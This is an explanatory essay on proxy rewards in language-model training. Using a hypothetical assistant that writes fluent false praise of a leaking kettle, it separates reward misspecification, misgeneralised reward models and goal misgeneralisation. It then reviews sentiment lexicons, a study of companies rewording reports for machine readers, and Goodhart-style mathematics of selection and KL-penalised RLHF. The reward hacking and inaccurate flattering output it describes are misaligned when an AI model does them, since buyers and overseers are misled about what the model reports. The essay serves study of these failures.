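# Word counts as a stand-in for quality, and goal misgeneralisation in learned policies

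## Background: three ways a word count can enter training

A developer who trains a language model to write good text needs a signal of how good each text is, but the signals that are easy to compute tend to measure something else. A count of positive words is among the simplest. Suppose a company trains an assistant to write helpful product reviews. Most of the products in its data are decent, so the helpful reviews contain many words like "sturdy", "excellent" and "reliable". A customer then gives the trained assistant the test notes on a kettle that leaks at the seam and has a faulty switch, and the assistant writes four fluent sentences of praise.

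The review alone doesn't show how this happened. The designer may have written the word count into the training score. A second model, trained on human judgements to do the scoring, may have learned to use the count on its own. Or the scores may have been right, and the assistant learned to write praise anyway. The fault is in a different place in each case, and fixing the wrong part won't remove the praise.

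### The vocabulary

Quality means what the designer wants from a text. For example, a review should be accurate about the product, useful to a buyer and well argued. A proxy, such as the positive-word count, is a measurable signal used in place of quality because the two were correlated in the available data. The count's usual form, the lexicon count, adds up the scores that a fixed word list assigns to the words in a text, such as +1 for "sturdy" and −1 for "leaks".

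The policy is the trained model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt, so training the review assistant makes some reviews of a given kettle more probable and others less probable. A reward is the number given to an output in training, and it determines whether that output becomes more or less probable. The training distribution is the mix of prompts and texts used in training, including how often each appears. In the example, it covers thousands of decent kettles and almost none that leak.

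Rewards can come from a formula or from people. Since people cannot read everything a model writes in training, developers often train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a text and returns one number that stands for how much people would prefer the text. It learns from comparisons: a rater sees two reviews of the same kettle and picks the better one. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, a popular way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets

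P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two reviews with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a review that leads by two points has a chance of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison records which review won but not why, and much of the trouble with wording comes from this omission.

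Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. Developers collect comparisons, fit the reward model, let the policy write reviews, score them with the reward model and shift the policy towards the reviews that score highly. They maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty, β × KL(policy ‖ starting model). The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of texts has moved from the starting model's, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this change. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

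Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen review relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. The policy still implies a reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, this reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between a review's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. If DPO makes praise of kettles more probable, the implied reward for that praise also rises.

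### The count as the designer's reward

A team without the money for raters might score each generated review with the lexicon count and train on that score. The count ranks old reviews of decent kettles roughly as a careful reader would, but it fails to do so for reviews of the leaking kettle. The accurate review, "The lid is sturdy, but the kettle leaks and the switch is faulty", scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while the false review, "A sturdy, excellent kettle with a reliable switch", scores 3. Training therefore moves the policy towards the false review, even though nothing in the training process has malfunctioned.

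This is reward misspecification, meaning that the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to correspond to the designer's actual preferences. It reserves the term "reward hacking" for gaining high reward by exploiting that mismatch. The reward is therefore misspecified as soon as the team writes the formula, even if no policy has exploited it yet. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming, which *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes as systems "exploiting a poor choice of what they are rewarded for".

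Other authors define the fault by ranking instead of size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking, and the two kettle reviews show that the count fails to do so. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a version that compares whole policies: a proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. An assistant that praises every product and one that reports the leaks are such a pair.

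### Sound comparisons and a faulty reward model

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that RLHF can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-written proxies. Ngo and colleagues likewise think that it avoids the most obvious misspecifications. But RLHF's reward model is also trained, so it can go wrong in the same ways as other trained models.

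Suppose the raters pick the more accurate and useful review in every pair. The kettles in the pairs are decent, so the better review is nearly always the warmer one too. A reward model that adds up positive words would fit these choices about as well as one that checks each review against the test notes, and it would have much less to learn. Casper and colleagues list this among the fundamental problems of RLHF, meaning problems that no improvement within the method fully removes. They write that reward models can become poor proxies "even from correctly-labeled training data", because many different functions may fit the same feedback, and that this can hold even with unlimited data. More pairs about decent kettles would therefore not determine which of the two reward models training produces.

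The damage appears once the policy trains against such a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats this as a distribution shift. The reward model learned from one collection of prompts and responses, but the optimised policy produces a different one, on which the reward model's predictions may not be accurate even if they were on the first. In the example, the comparisons never paired a gushing review of a leaking kettle with an honest one. The policy now produces many gushing reviews, and the reward model scores them highly.

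Whether to call this misgeneralisation or misspecification depends on what counts as the specification. If it is the set of comparisons, the specification is correct and the reward model has misgeneralised from it. If it is the reward model's score, which is the only signal that reaches the policy, the specification is wrong in the same way as the lexicon count. Both descriptions are correct, the first for the reward model and the second for the policy trained on its score.

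The description assumes that the raters judged well. If they preferred the cheerful review of the leaking kettle, the feedback was wrong before any model learned from it, and the case is ordinary misspecification. That is a real possibility because, as Casper and colleagues point out, reward models learn what people approve of, not what benefits them.

### Correct rewards and a policy that learned praise

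Suppose now that every reward is correct. An expert with the test notes marks each review the policy writes in training, and gives high marks only to accurate and useful ones, but all the kettles happen to be good. "Report what the notes show" and "write praise" then lead to much the same reviews and earn much the same marks, so the rewards cannot separate the two rules. Which rule the policy follows depends on the biases of the network and the training procedure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, for instance because they rest on simpler features. In this example, writing praise takes only a stock of warm adjectives, which is simpler than checking each review against the test notes.

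The story works only if the leaking kettles were absent or rare in training. If the policy had praised them then, the expert would have marked it down and training would have moved it away from praise.

This is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term for a model that behaves as though it were optimising an unintended goal despite correct feedback during training. The behaviour must also remain competent. If the assistant had responded to the leaking kettle with gibberish, Ngo and colleagues would call it capability misgeneralisation, in which the model fails to act competently in an unfamiliar situation. The kettle review is fluent and on topic, so the model has kept its skill but applied it to an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues' formal definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended task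 in the new situation. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, and do not require the network to represent a goal, let alone desire to reach it.

### Scoring the bad reviews again

One can distinguish the routes by scoring the bad reviews with the same reward the policy trained on and having a reader who knows the test notes judge them as well.

| How the count got in | Training reward, applied to the false praise | Judgement of an informed reader | Name |
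|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's formula | High | Low | Reward misspecification |
| A reward model fitted to sound comparisons | High | Low | Misgeneralised reward model, which the policy meets as a misspecified reward |
| A policy trained on correct rewards | Low | Low | Goal misgeneralisation |

Of the three cases, only goal misgeneralisation receives a low score from the training reward. The designer's formula and the faulty reward model produce the same pattern as each other, so telling them apart requires looking at where each reward came from. The formula rests only on the designer's choice, while the reward model was trained on raters' comparisons. If those raters now compared the false praise with an honest review, their choices would contradict the reward model.

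Suppose the developers train the policy further, adding leaking kettles to the prompts but keeping the same source of rewards. By the same reasoning, if the rewards come from the formula or the faulty reward model, false praise will still earn high rewards, and the policy should produce at least as much of it as before. If the rewards are correct, false praise will start to earn low rewards, and the policy should stop producing it.

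DPO complicates this because it has no separate reward to apply. The implied reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that has drifted towards praise gives praise a high implied reward, whatever caused the drift. Only new human comparisons can then show whether the feedback was sound. The same network is also both reward model and policy, so we can't distinguish a misgeneralised reward model from a misgeneralised policy.

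All of this requires a judge who has the facts. A reader who has never seen the test notes may find the false review's praise convincing, and the review would then pass every check in the table. Casper and colleagues note more generally that people cannot give informative feedback on examples when they can see only part of the situation.

### Strict and loose uses of the terms

The strict usage rests on a comparison of three objectives, which Shah and colleagues take from earlier work: the one the designers intend, the one they actually build the system with, and the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming, or "outer" misalignment, is a gap between the first and the second. Goal misgeneralisation, or "inner" misalignment, is a gap between the second and the third. Shah and colleagues add that the feedback is incorrect in specification gaming but underspecified in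 goal misgeneralisation, meaning that several goals are consistent with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the field in the same way. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misspecification "often" to under-specification, which Shah and colleagues associate with goal misgeneralisation.

Some authors hardly distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation, with specification gaming and reward overoptimisation, among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" under which people discuss reward hacking. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) has reward hacking in its title but classes the failure it studies as goal misgeneralisation. Its models train on questions whose correct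 answer is under the letter A. On the strict reading, only goal misgeneralisation fits, because the answer key was correct and no wrong answer earned a reward.

Using the term "reward hacking" loosely does little harm in a paper whose only point is that a model pursued a proxy. But a team trying to fix a model may rewrite a sound reward if it calls every false review "reward hacking". Authors also disagree about borderline cases, mainly where nobody knows what the raters would have preferred.

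A single system can have both faults, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* both acknowledge. A reward model might score warm words too highly in kettle reviews, and the policy might then use them in summaries of medicine leaflets too. If the developers rescored both with the same reward model, the false kettle reviews would get high marks and the rosy leaflet summaries would get low ones. The developers would then need to correct the reward, and they would also have a policy that had generalised badly.

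## How word lists score a text, and how writers learned to satisfy them

The word list in the kettle example gave every listed word +1 or −1. Published lists are longer and more carefully chosen. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) presents one for social media posts, and *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) presents one for company reports. Both lists measure sentiment, which is how favourable or unfavourable the wording of a text is. Sentiment can serve as a proxy for quality wherever good things tend to attract favourable words. Once the finance list was public, companies could look up which words would count against them, and researchers later checked whether companies used those words less.

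### Building a list

Hutto and Gilbert started from three older word banks and added emoticons, slang and acronyms such as "LOL", which gave them more than 9,000 candidates. Ten people then rated each candidate out of context, from −4 for extremely negative to +4 for extremely positive, and the average became its value. "Okay" got 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Hutto and Gilbert dropped every candidate that averaged zero or whose ratings varied too much (a standard deviation of 2.5 or more), which left just over 7,500.

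The raters were online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so Hutto and Gilbert took precautions against careless answers. Each worker had to pass a reading test and a training session. Every batch of 25 items contained five with known ratings, and Hutto and Gilbert threw out the batch if a worker's answers were too far off on three of them. Workers also earned a bonus for staying close to the group's average, and the instructions asked for the value that "most other people" would choose. The ratings therefore reflect a shared view of how a word sounds and don't measure whether any text is good.

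Loughran and McDonald worried instead that a word can be negative in one field and neutral in another. Finance researchers at the time often counted negative words with the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a list made for psychology and sociology. When Loughran and McDonald applied it to 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008, 73.8 per cent of the negative count came from words that are typically not negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "liability" and "vice". A company could raise its negative count by naming its vice-presidents. Other listed words, such as "mine" and "cancer", mostly indicated the company's industry.

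Their replacement has 2,337 words that usually are negative in finance, including "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement". The simplest score from such a list is a share:

negative score = 100 × (listed negative words in the report) / (all words in the report).

Loughran and McDonald also tried a weighted count, which gives each listed word in a report the weight

w = [(1 + log tf) / (1 + log a)] × log(N / df).

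Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the report, a is the report's average word count, N is the number of reports in the sample and df is the number of reports that contain the word. A word that doesn't appear gets a weight of zero. The first factor makes the hundredth "loss" add much less than the first. The second factor reduces the weight of words that nearly every report contains. "Loss" appears in over 90 per cent of reports, so its weight falls by about nine-tenths, while the weight of the rare word "aggravates" rises roughly eightfold. With these weights, the Harvard list and the finance list generally gave similar results. Misclassified words distort a score most when they are frequent, and the weighting reduces the influence of frequent words.

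### Four short reviews and their scores

VADER's list also gives "marvelous" 2.9, "beautifully" 2.7 and "weak" −1.9. The table uses these values to score four short film reviews, first as a plain sum and then with Hutto and Gilbert's rules for grammar and emphasis. It shows the totals before VADER converts them to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Review | Plain sum | With VADER's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, marvelous, beautifully made" | 3.1 + 2.9 + 2.7 = 8.7 | 8.7 |
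| "The plot is weak but the last hour is great" | −1.9 + 3.1 = 1.2 | −0.95 + 4.65 = 3.7 |
| "Not great, not marvelous" | 3.1 + 2.9 = 6.0 | Below zero |
| "Great, another marvelous sequel", meant ironically | 3.1 + 2.9 = 6.0 | 6.0 |

Only the second review would help someone decide whether to see the film, and it has the lowest plain sum. The first review is empty and scores highest. The third is unfavourable, yet its plain sum is five times that of the second, because the sum doesn't account for "not".

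To find the rules, two experts searched 800 strongly worded tweets for features that changed how intense the sentiment seemed. They settled on five: exclamation marks, capital letters, degree words such as "extremely" or "marginally", the word "but", and negation. VADER looks for a negation in the three words before a listed word, which according to Hutto and Gilbert catches nearly 90 per cent of the cases where negation reverses the meaning. This corrects the third review's score. VADER also halves the sentiment before "but" and raises the sentiment after it by half. The second review's score rises to 3.7 as a result, which is probably closer to how favourable it sounds, though the empty review still scores more than twice as much.

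VADER's rules for emphasis are a sound way to measure sentiment but don't help measure quality. Hutto and Gilbert had 30 people rate versions of the same tweets that differed only in emphasis, and built the average differences into VADER. Capitals added 0.733 points, and the first, second and third exclamation marks added 0.291, 0.215 and 0.208. By these figures, changing "great" to "GREAT!!!" adds about 1.4 points but gives a reader no more information about the film. The rules that improved the measurement therefore also gave writers new ways to raise the score.

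Grammar rules leave some errors uncorrected. They don't detect irony, so the fourth review keeps its 6.0. They also don't check whether a review is true, as the false kettle review showed. Nor do they check whether praise is relevant, so a reviewer who praises the cinema's marvelous popcorn gets 2.9 points for it.

Length is hard to correct for. Under a plain sum, repeating the empty review doubles its score to 17.4. Dividing by the number of words, as in the finance score, removes the gain from repetition but widens the empty review's lead over the informative one. The empty review has four words and scores about 2.2 per word, while the informative one has ten and scores 0.12. The empty review's score is now about eighteen times as high, up from about seven times under the sum, because the words that explain something are mostly neutral and lower the average.

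### Why the count can work on ordinary text

Word-list scores can do well on text that people wrote for reasons other than scoring well. Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER with the average judgement of 20 raters on 4,200 tweets, all but 200 of them taken from Twitter's public timeline. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with that average, and a single rater's had 0.888. VADER did better than single raters at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, with 0.96 against 0.84 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. These results show that a word list with a few rules can recover the general tone of a tweet. They don't show that VADER understands tweets better than a person does, because one person's rating is a noisy guide to the average of twenty.

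Most of that success probably comes from the words themselves. When Hutto and Gilbert added the same rules to every list and learned model in their comparison, correlations improved by only 5.2 per cent on average and F1 by 2.1 per cent. A plain sum of word scores gives the wrong result for sentences like "not great, not marvelous", but such sentences are evidently too rare to reduce its overall accuracy much.

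If a kettle is well made, its buyers are pleased, and pleased buyers use words like "sturdy". Because the kettle's quality affects their opinion, and their opinion affects their words, a word count can be evidence of quality as well as sentiment. It can also be evidence of whether a favourable review is accurate, although it measures neither quality nor accuracy. Irony and misplaced praise add noise, which partly averages out over thousands of reviews. This depends on buyers choosing words to describe the kettle rather than to earn points.

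Loughran and McDonald found a similar connection in finance. They sorted companies into five groups by the share of negative words in their annual reports and compared their stock returns, relative to the market, over four days from the filing date. When they used the finance list, groups with a larger share of negative words had lower returns, but the Harvard list showed no clear pattern. Their lists were also related to trading volume, later volatility, and whether companies were accused of fraud or reported weak financial controls.

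Positive words have been less useful in such research. Loughran and McDonald think this is because companies often report bad news with a negated positive, as in "did not benefit", but rarely report good news with a negated negative, as in "not downgraded". They also recognised that managers may avoid negative language when they know readers use a report to value the company. Managers therefore had reason to slant their wording even when most readers were human.

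### Company reports after the finance list appeared

*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether companies changed their wording once investors' software could count it. The main sample has 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016, taken from EDGAR, the public database of the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The final version appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023.

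The researchers could not observe who ran a word list on a report, so they counted downloads instead. They classed requests as machine downloads if they came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that fetched reports from more than 50 companies in a day. For each new report, they averaged the machine downloads that the company's earlier reports had received over roughly the previous year, counting only the first seven days after each one appeared. They used the logarithm of that average to estimate how many machine readers the company could expect when it wrote the new report.

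By this method, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 per cent of all downloads. Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade by algorithm, had the most machine downloads among institutional investors. A fund may download a report without scoring its wording, so Cao and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on machine reading.

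The publication of the Loughran–McDonald list in 2011 gave them an event to study. It became the leading list for scoring financial text by algorithm, while the Harvard list had been available since the 1990s. If companies were writing for the software, those with many machine readers should have cut words on the new list after 2011, compared with companies that had few. Words on the Harvard list should not have shown the same drop. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in one group with the change in another, so that any trend common to both cancels out. In simplified form, the equation is

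N = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + controls + company effect + year effect + error.

N is the number of listed negative words per 100 words, and M measures machine downloads. Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010, and the analysis leaves out 2011. The controls include other downloads, company size, profitability and past stock returns. The coefficient of interest, β₁, gives the additional change after 2011 for companies with more machine downloads.

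Cao and colleagues estimated β₁ at −0.050 with company effects and −0.062 with industry effects instead. After 2011, a company one standard deviation (1.763 units) higher in machine downloads therefore cut about 0.09 to 0.11 listed negative words per 100, relative to other companies. The average report had 1.63 per 100, so a 1,000-word passage with about 16 of these words would lose one. Both estimates are significant at the 1 per cent level, but few human readers would notice the effect in a single report.

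The Harvard count did not fall. Its coefficient was 0.010 with industry effects, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.029 with company effects, a significant increase. Cao and colleagues think that managers may have been swapping words on one list for synonyms on the other. If they are right, some companies reported the same news in words that weren't on the new list. But most of the Harvard count in annual reports comes from words like "tax" and "cost", so its rise is weak evidence for that reading.

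### How far the evidence supports the causal claim

Companies were also recovering from the financial crisis around 2011, and may have had less bad news to report. The words "restatement", "misstatement" and "closure" were among those that declined most in proportion to their earlier use, falling by between 10 and 35 per cent. These words name real events, so companies would use them less if fewer of those events happened. Cao and colleagues therefore controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. These controls cover some of the most obvious kinds of bad news, though not every kind.

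The SEC also phased in a rule on machine-readable financial statements for all companies between 2009 and 2011. The year effects would absorb any change that the rule caused equally across companies, but not one that was larger among heavily downloaded companies, which tend to be big and heavily traded.

A comparison over time best answers both worries. Cao and colleagues plotted the difference between the two negative scores separately for the third of reports with the most expected machine downloads and the third with the fewest. The two groups moved together until 2011, after which words on the finance list became relatively rarer in the heavily downloaded group. Any other explanation would have to account for why the groups separated then and why the change involved the finance list in particular.

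The publication date is an imperfect cutoff because Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in January 2009. A well-informed company could have started adapting two years early, which would put some of the response into the "before" period and make the estimated change too small. The early posting also makes it harder to attribute the response to the journal publication. However, the paper had only ten citations before 2011, which suggests that few people were using it.

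The managers' motive is inferred from the numbers, since nobody watched them write. Cao and colleagues give a supporting anecdote about Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, who took coaching to avoid words and phrases that trading algorithms might pick up. Differences between companies also fit the inferred motive. Companies about to raise a lot of outside money, which have more to gain from a good impression, cut the listed words more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. A manager who leaves out bad news can end up in court, which limits how far the wording can depart from the facts. Training a language model on the same score imposes no such limit unless its designers build in a penalty.

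The study shows a change in wording but has no independent measure of whether the reports became worse. Cao and colleagues did find, however, that the finance list's score became less useful for predicting stock returns after 2011. This would be expected if companies had learned to manage the score, since it would then depend less on their real condition. But Cao and colleagues point out that signals of this kind often lose predictive power once researchers publish them, because investors start trading on them. Either cause, or both, could explain the weaker prediction.

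The meaning of the listed words may also be changing. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the Loughran–McDonald negative words have become less negative over time in annual reports. Deliberate avoidance could contribute, for instance if companies dropped the words from passages about real trouble but kept them in routine ones. Ordinary changes in usage could have the same effect. The list's maintainers revise it, and the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year they removed a word from a category.

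### Later tests with speech and a language model

Cao and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in speech, using audio software to score 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016. Managers' voices scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on positivity at companies with machine downloads one standard deviation higher. Controlling for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts barely changed this result. But the test has no equivalent of the 2011 event, so it supports the causal claim less strongly than the evidence from written reports does. Companies that attract machine readers might differ from others in ways that also make their managers sound cheerful.

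A second event came in 2018, when Google researchers released BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and context. A count of single words can miss the negation in "did not benefit", but a BERT-based classifier uses the whole sentence. EDGAR's public download logs ended in 2017, so Cao and colleagues used two other measures of machine readership. The first was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The second was the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors were headquartered. Most of those investors had chosen their locations before AI mattered to them, so the second measure is less likely to reflect something about the company itself.

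They then used a finance version of BERT to classify the sentences in the section of each annual report where management discusses the results, and calculated the proportion classed as negative. After 2018, this proportion fell more at companies with higher machine readership on either measure. If the companies were responding to the new technology, replacing a word list with a model that classifies whole sentences did not stop writers from adapting.

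This second test is weaker than the first. It covers 2016 to 2019 and leaves out 2018, so there is only one year of reports after the event. The finance version of BERT dates from 2020, so the companies could not have tried out their drafts on the model that later scored them. They could have used other software that reacts to similar sentences, or learned from coaches and advisers what such software tends to mark as negative. They could also have had better news to report in 2019 that the controls for size, profitability and growth did not capture.

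## What optimisation does to a word count

Companies had years to adapt their reports to a word list, and the risk of lawsuits limited how far they went. A developer who uses a word count to choose among a model's drafts, or to train the model, can push the count much further within days. Goodhart's law is the general rule that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. For a word count, simple algebra shows how much quality improves when the score is raised, and under what conditions it doesn't improve.

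### Choosing the best of a hundred drafts

The simplest kind of optimisation involves no training. A developer generates 100 drafts of a review, scores each with the lexicon count and publishes the one with the highest score. Write a draft's score as

P = Q + E.

P is the proxy, Q is the draft's quality on the same scale, and E is the error, the part of the score unrelated to quality, such as stock adjectives. We measure each from its average over all drafts, so all three average zero. We also assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σQ and σE.

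The developer sees only P and wants the average quality of drafts with that score, E[Q | P], where the E before the bracket stands for an average. To find it, look for a number b that makes the remainder Q − bP uncorrelated with P. The covariance of the remainder with P is σQ² − b(σQ² + σE²), which is zero when b = σQ² / (σQ² + σE²). Because Q and P are jointly normal, an uncorrelated remainder is also independent of P, so it averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

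E[Q | P] = P × σQ² / (σQ² + σE²).

If the error varies twice as much as quality (σQ = 1 and σE = 2), each extra point of score comes with only a fifth of a point of quality on average. The score's standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, and the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft therefore scores about 5.6 points above average but is only about 1.1 points above average in quality. A developer who could select on quality directly would gain about 2.5 points of quality.

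| Drafts to choose from | Rise in proxy | Rise in quality | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

Selection still helps here, since quality rises in every row. The harm comes from treating the score as a measure of quality, because the score overestimates quality by more as the number of drafts grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. By that definition, no number of drafts in this example produces overoptimisation.

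### When praise displaces content

Quality and error are probably not independent in a short review. If the review has a length limit, each additional word of praise takes a place that could have held a fact about the kettle. Drafts with more praise then tend to have less content, which gives Q and E a negative covariance, c. The same derivation now gives

change in quality per point of proxy = (σQ² + c) / (σQ² + σE² + 2c).

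The denominator is the variance of P, which is positive, so the slope has the same sign as the numerator. Quality falls as the score rises when c is below −σQ². In the example with σQ = 1 and σE = 2, selection at c = −1 has no effect on quality. At c = −1.5 the slope is −0.25, and the best of 100 drafts scores about 3.5 points above average while its quality is about 0.9 points below. A covariance can't exceed σQ × σE in size, so this reversal is possible only when the error varies more than quality does.

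A developer would have a good chance of catching such a reversal. If c is below −σQ², the count is negatively correlated with quality among ordinary drafts too, and a developer who read a few dozen of them carefully would see that the gushing ones were worse.

A relationship that changes as the score climbs is harder to notice. Suppose the first extra words of praise replace filler such as "I have to say that", and later ones replace the sentence about the leak. Quality might then rise, level off and fall, even though it was positively correlated with the score in the ordinary drafts. The formula cannot represent this, because a single covariance between normal variables always gives a straight line.

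### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. They are less rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, which is one where the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Word counts could be heavy-tailed if drafts had no length limit. A model that occasionally gets stuck repeating "great" would produce a few drafts with enormous scores, and a developer who generated enough drafts would eventually choose one of them.

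Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that quality and error are independent, that the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold for selecting drafts by score rises, the average quality of the selected drafts approaches the average for all drafts, so the gain from selection disappears. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

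A draft can get a very high score because it is exceptionally good or because the error in its score is exceptionally large. When large errors are much more common than large differences in quality, nearly every very high score comes from error. If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of drafts scoring above a threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises.

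Catastrophic Goodhart leaves average quality where it started. It can't push quality lower when the proxy's error is independent of quality, so a review worse than an ordinary draft must have another cause, such as praise that takes the place of content.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Some texts were random strings of tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process, and a chat model wrote the others. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores and found none high enough to matter. This suggests light-tailed errors, although they could measure only the reward, not the error.

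A word count for texts of fixed length has a maximum, so strictly speaking it can't be heavy-tailed. The same is true of any reward model's scores for texts of limited length. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over their possible range.

### Training with a KL penalty

Selection picks among drafts that the model already writes, whereas training changes how probable each draft is. Let π0(y) be the starting model's probability of writing text y, let π(y) be the trained policy's, and let r(y) be the reward. With a KL penalty, training aims to maximise

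Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)],

where both sums run over all texts. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π* itself. In short, π*(y) ∝ π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β): training multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales.

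Now suppose that the reward is one fifth of the summed word values from VADER's list, that β = 0.5, that all texts have the same length, and that the starting model picks each word independently. The factor for a text then splits into one factor per word, exp(v/(5β)) = exp(0.4v), where v is the word's value. Optimisation multiplies the probability of "great" (v = 3.1) relative to a neutral word by exp(1.24), or about 3.5, and that of "bad" (v = −2.5) by exp(−1), or about 0.37.

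Nothing in these factors depends on the product under review. They are the same for a sound kettle and a leaking one.

For example, suppose that out of every 100 words the starting model writes, 4 score the same as "great", 2 score the same as "bad" and 94 are neutral. The best policy writes about 13 words like "great", fewer than 1 like "bad" and about 87 neutral ones. The average reward for a 100-word review rises from about 1.5 to 7.6. Positive words have replaced roughly seven neutral ones, which are the kind that contain most of a review's explanation.

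The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, "great" becomes 1.9 times as likely relative to a neutral word, while at β = 0.1 it becomes almost 500 times as likely. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, which here consist only of the highest-valued word on the list, repeated.

A real language model chooses each word in the light of the words before it. The formula for whole texts still holds, but the factor for a single word changes to

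exp(v/(5β)) × the average of exp(later reward/β) over the starting model's continuations.

The second part favours a neutral word if cheerful words tend to follow it, so "bride" could become more likely. Context also limits the effect. If "great" almost never follows "the kettle leaks, which is", it will remain rare there even after its probability has multiplied by 3.5. The policy might instead avoid mentioning the leak, since praise is more likely in texts that don't mention it. Training may also stop well short of the best policy because the network has limited capacity and practice.

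### What the penalty can and cannot limit

The penalty controls how far the policy moves, but it doesn't improve the rate at which proxy turns into quality. Return to the normal model, with the score P as the reward. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(P/β) shifts its mean by the variance of P divided by β and leaves its shape unchanged. The KL divergence is then the square of that shift divided by twice the variance. In the example with σQ = 1 and σE = 2, this gives

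rise in proxy = √(10 × KL), and rise in quality = one fifth of that.

Allowing four times as much KL divergence doubles both gains, but four fifths of the rise in the score is still error.

With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty may not even limit how far the score moves. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally writes a text with an enormous score.

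Suppose a policy raises the probability of a reward above 1,000 to one in 1,000, which adds at least about 1 to the average reward. If that probability was originally 1,000⁻³, as in a heavy tail that falls with the cube of the reward, the KL divergence is about 0.013. If it was e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as in an exponential tail, the KL divergence is about 1. With a larger threshold t in place of 1,000, and the probability raised to 1/t, the first divergence approaches zero as t grows, while the second stays near 1.

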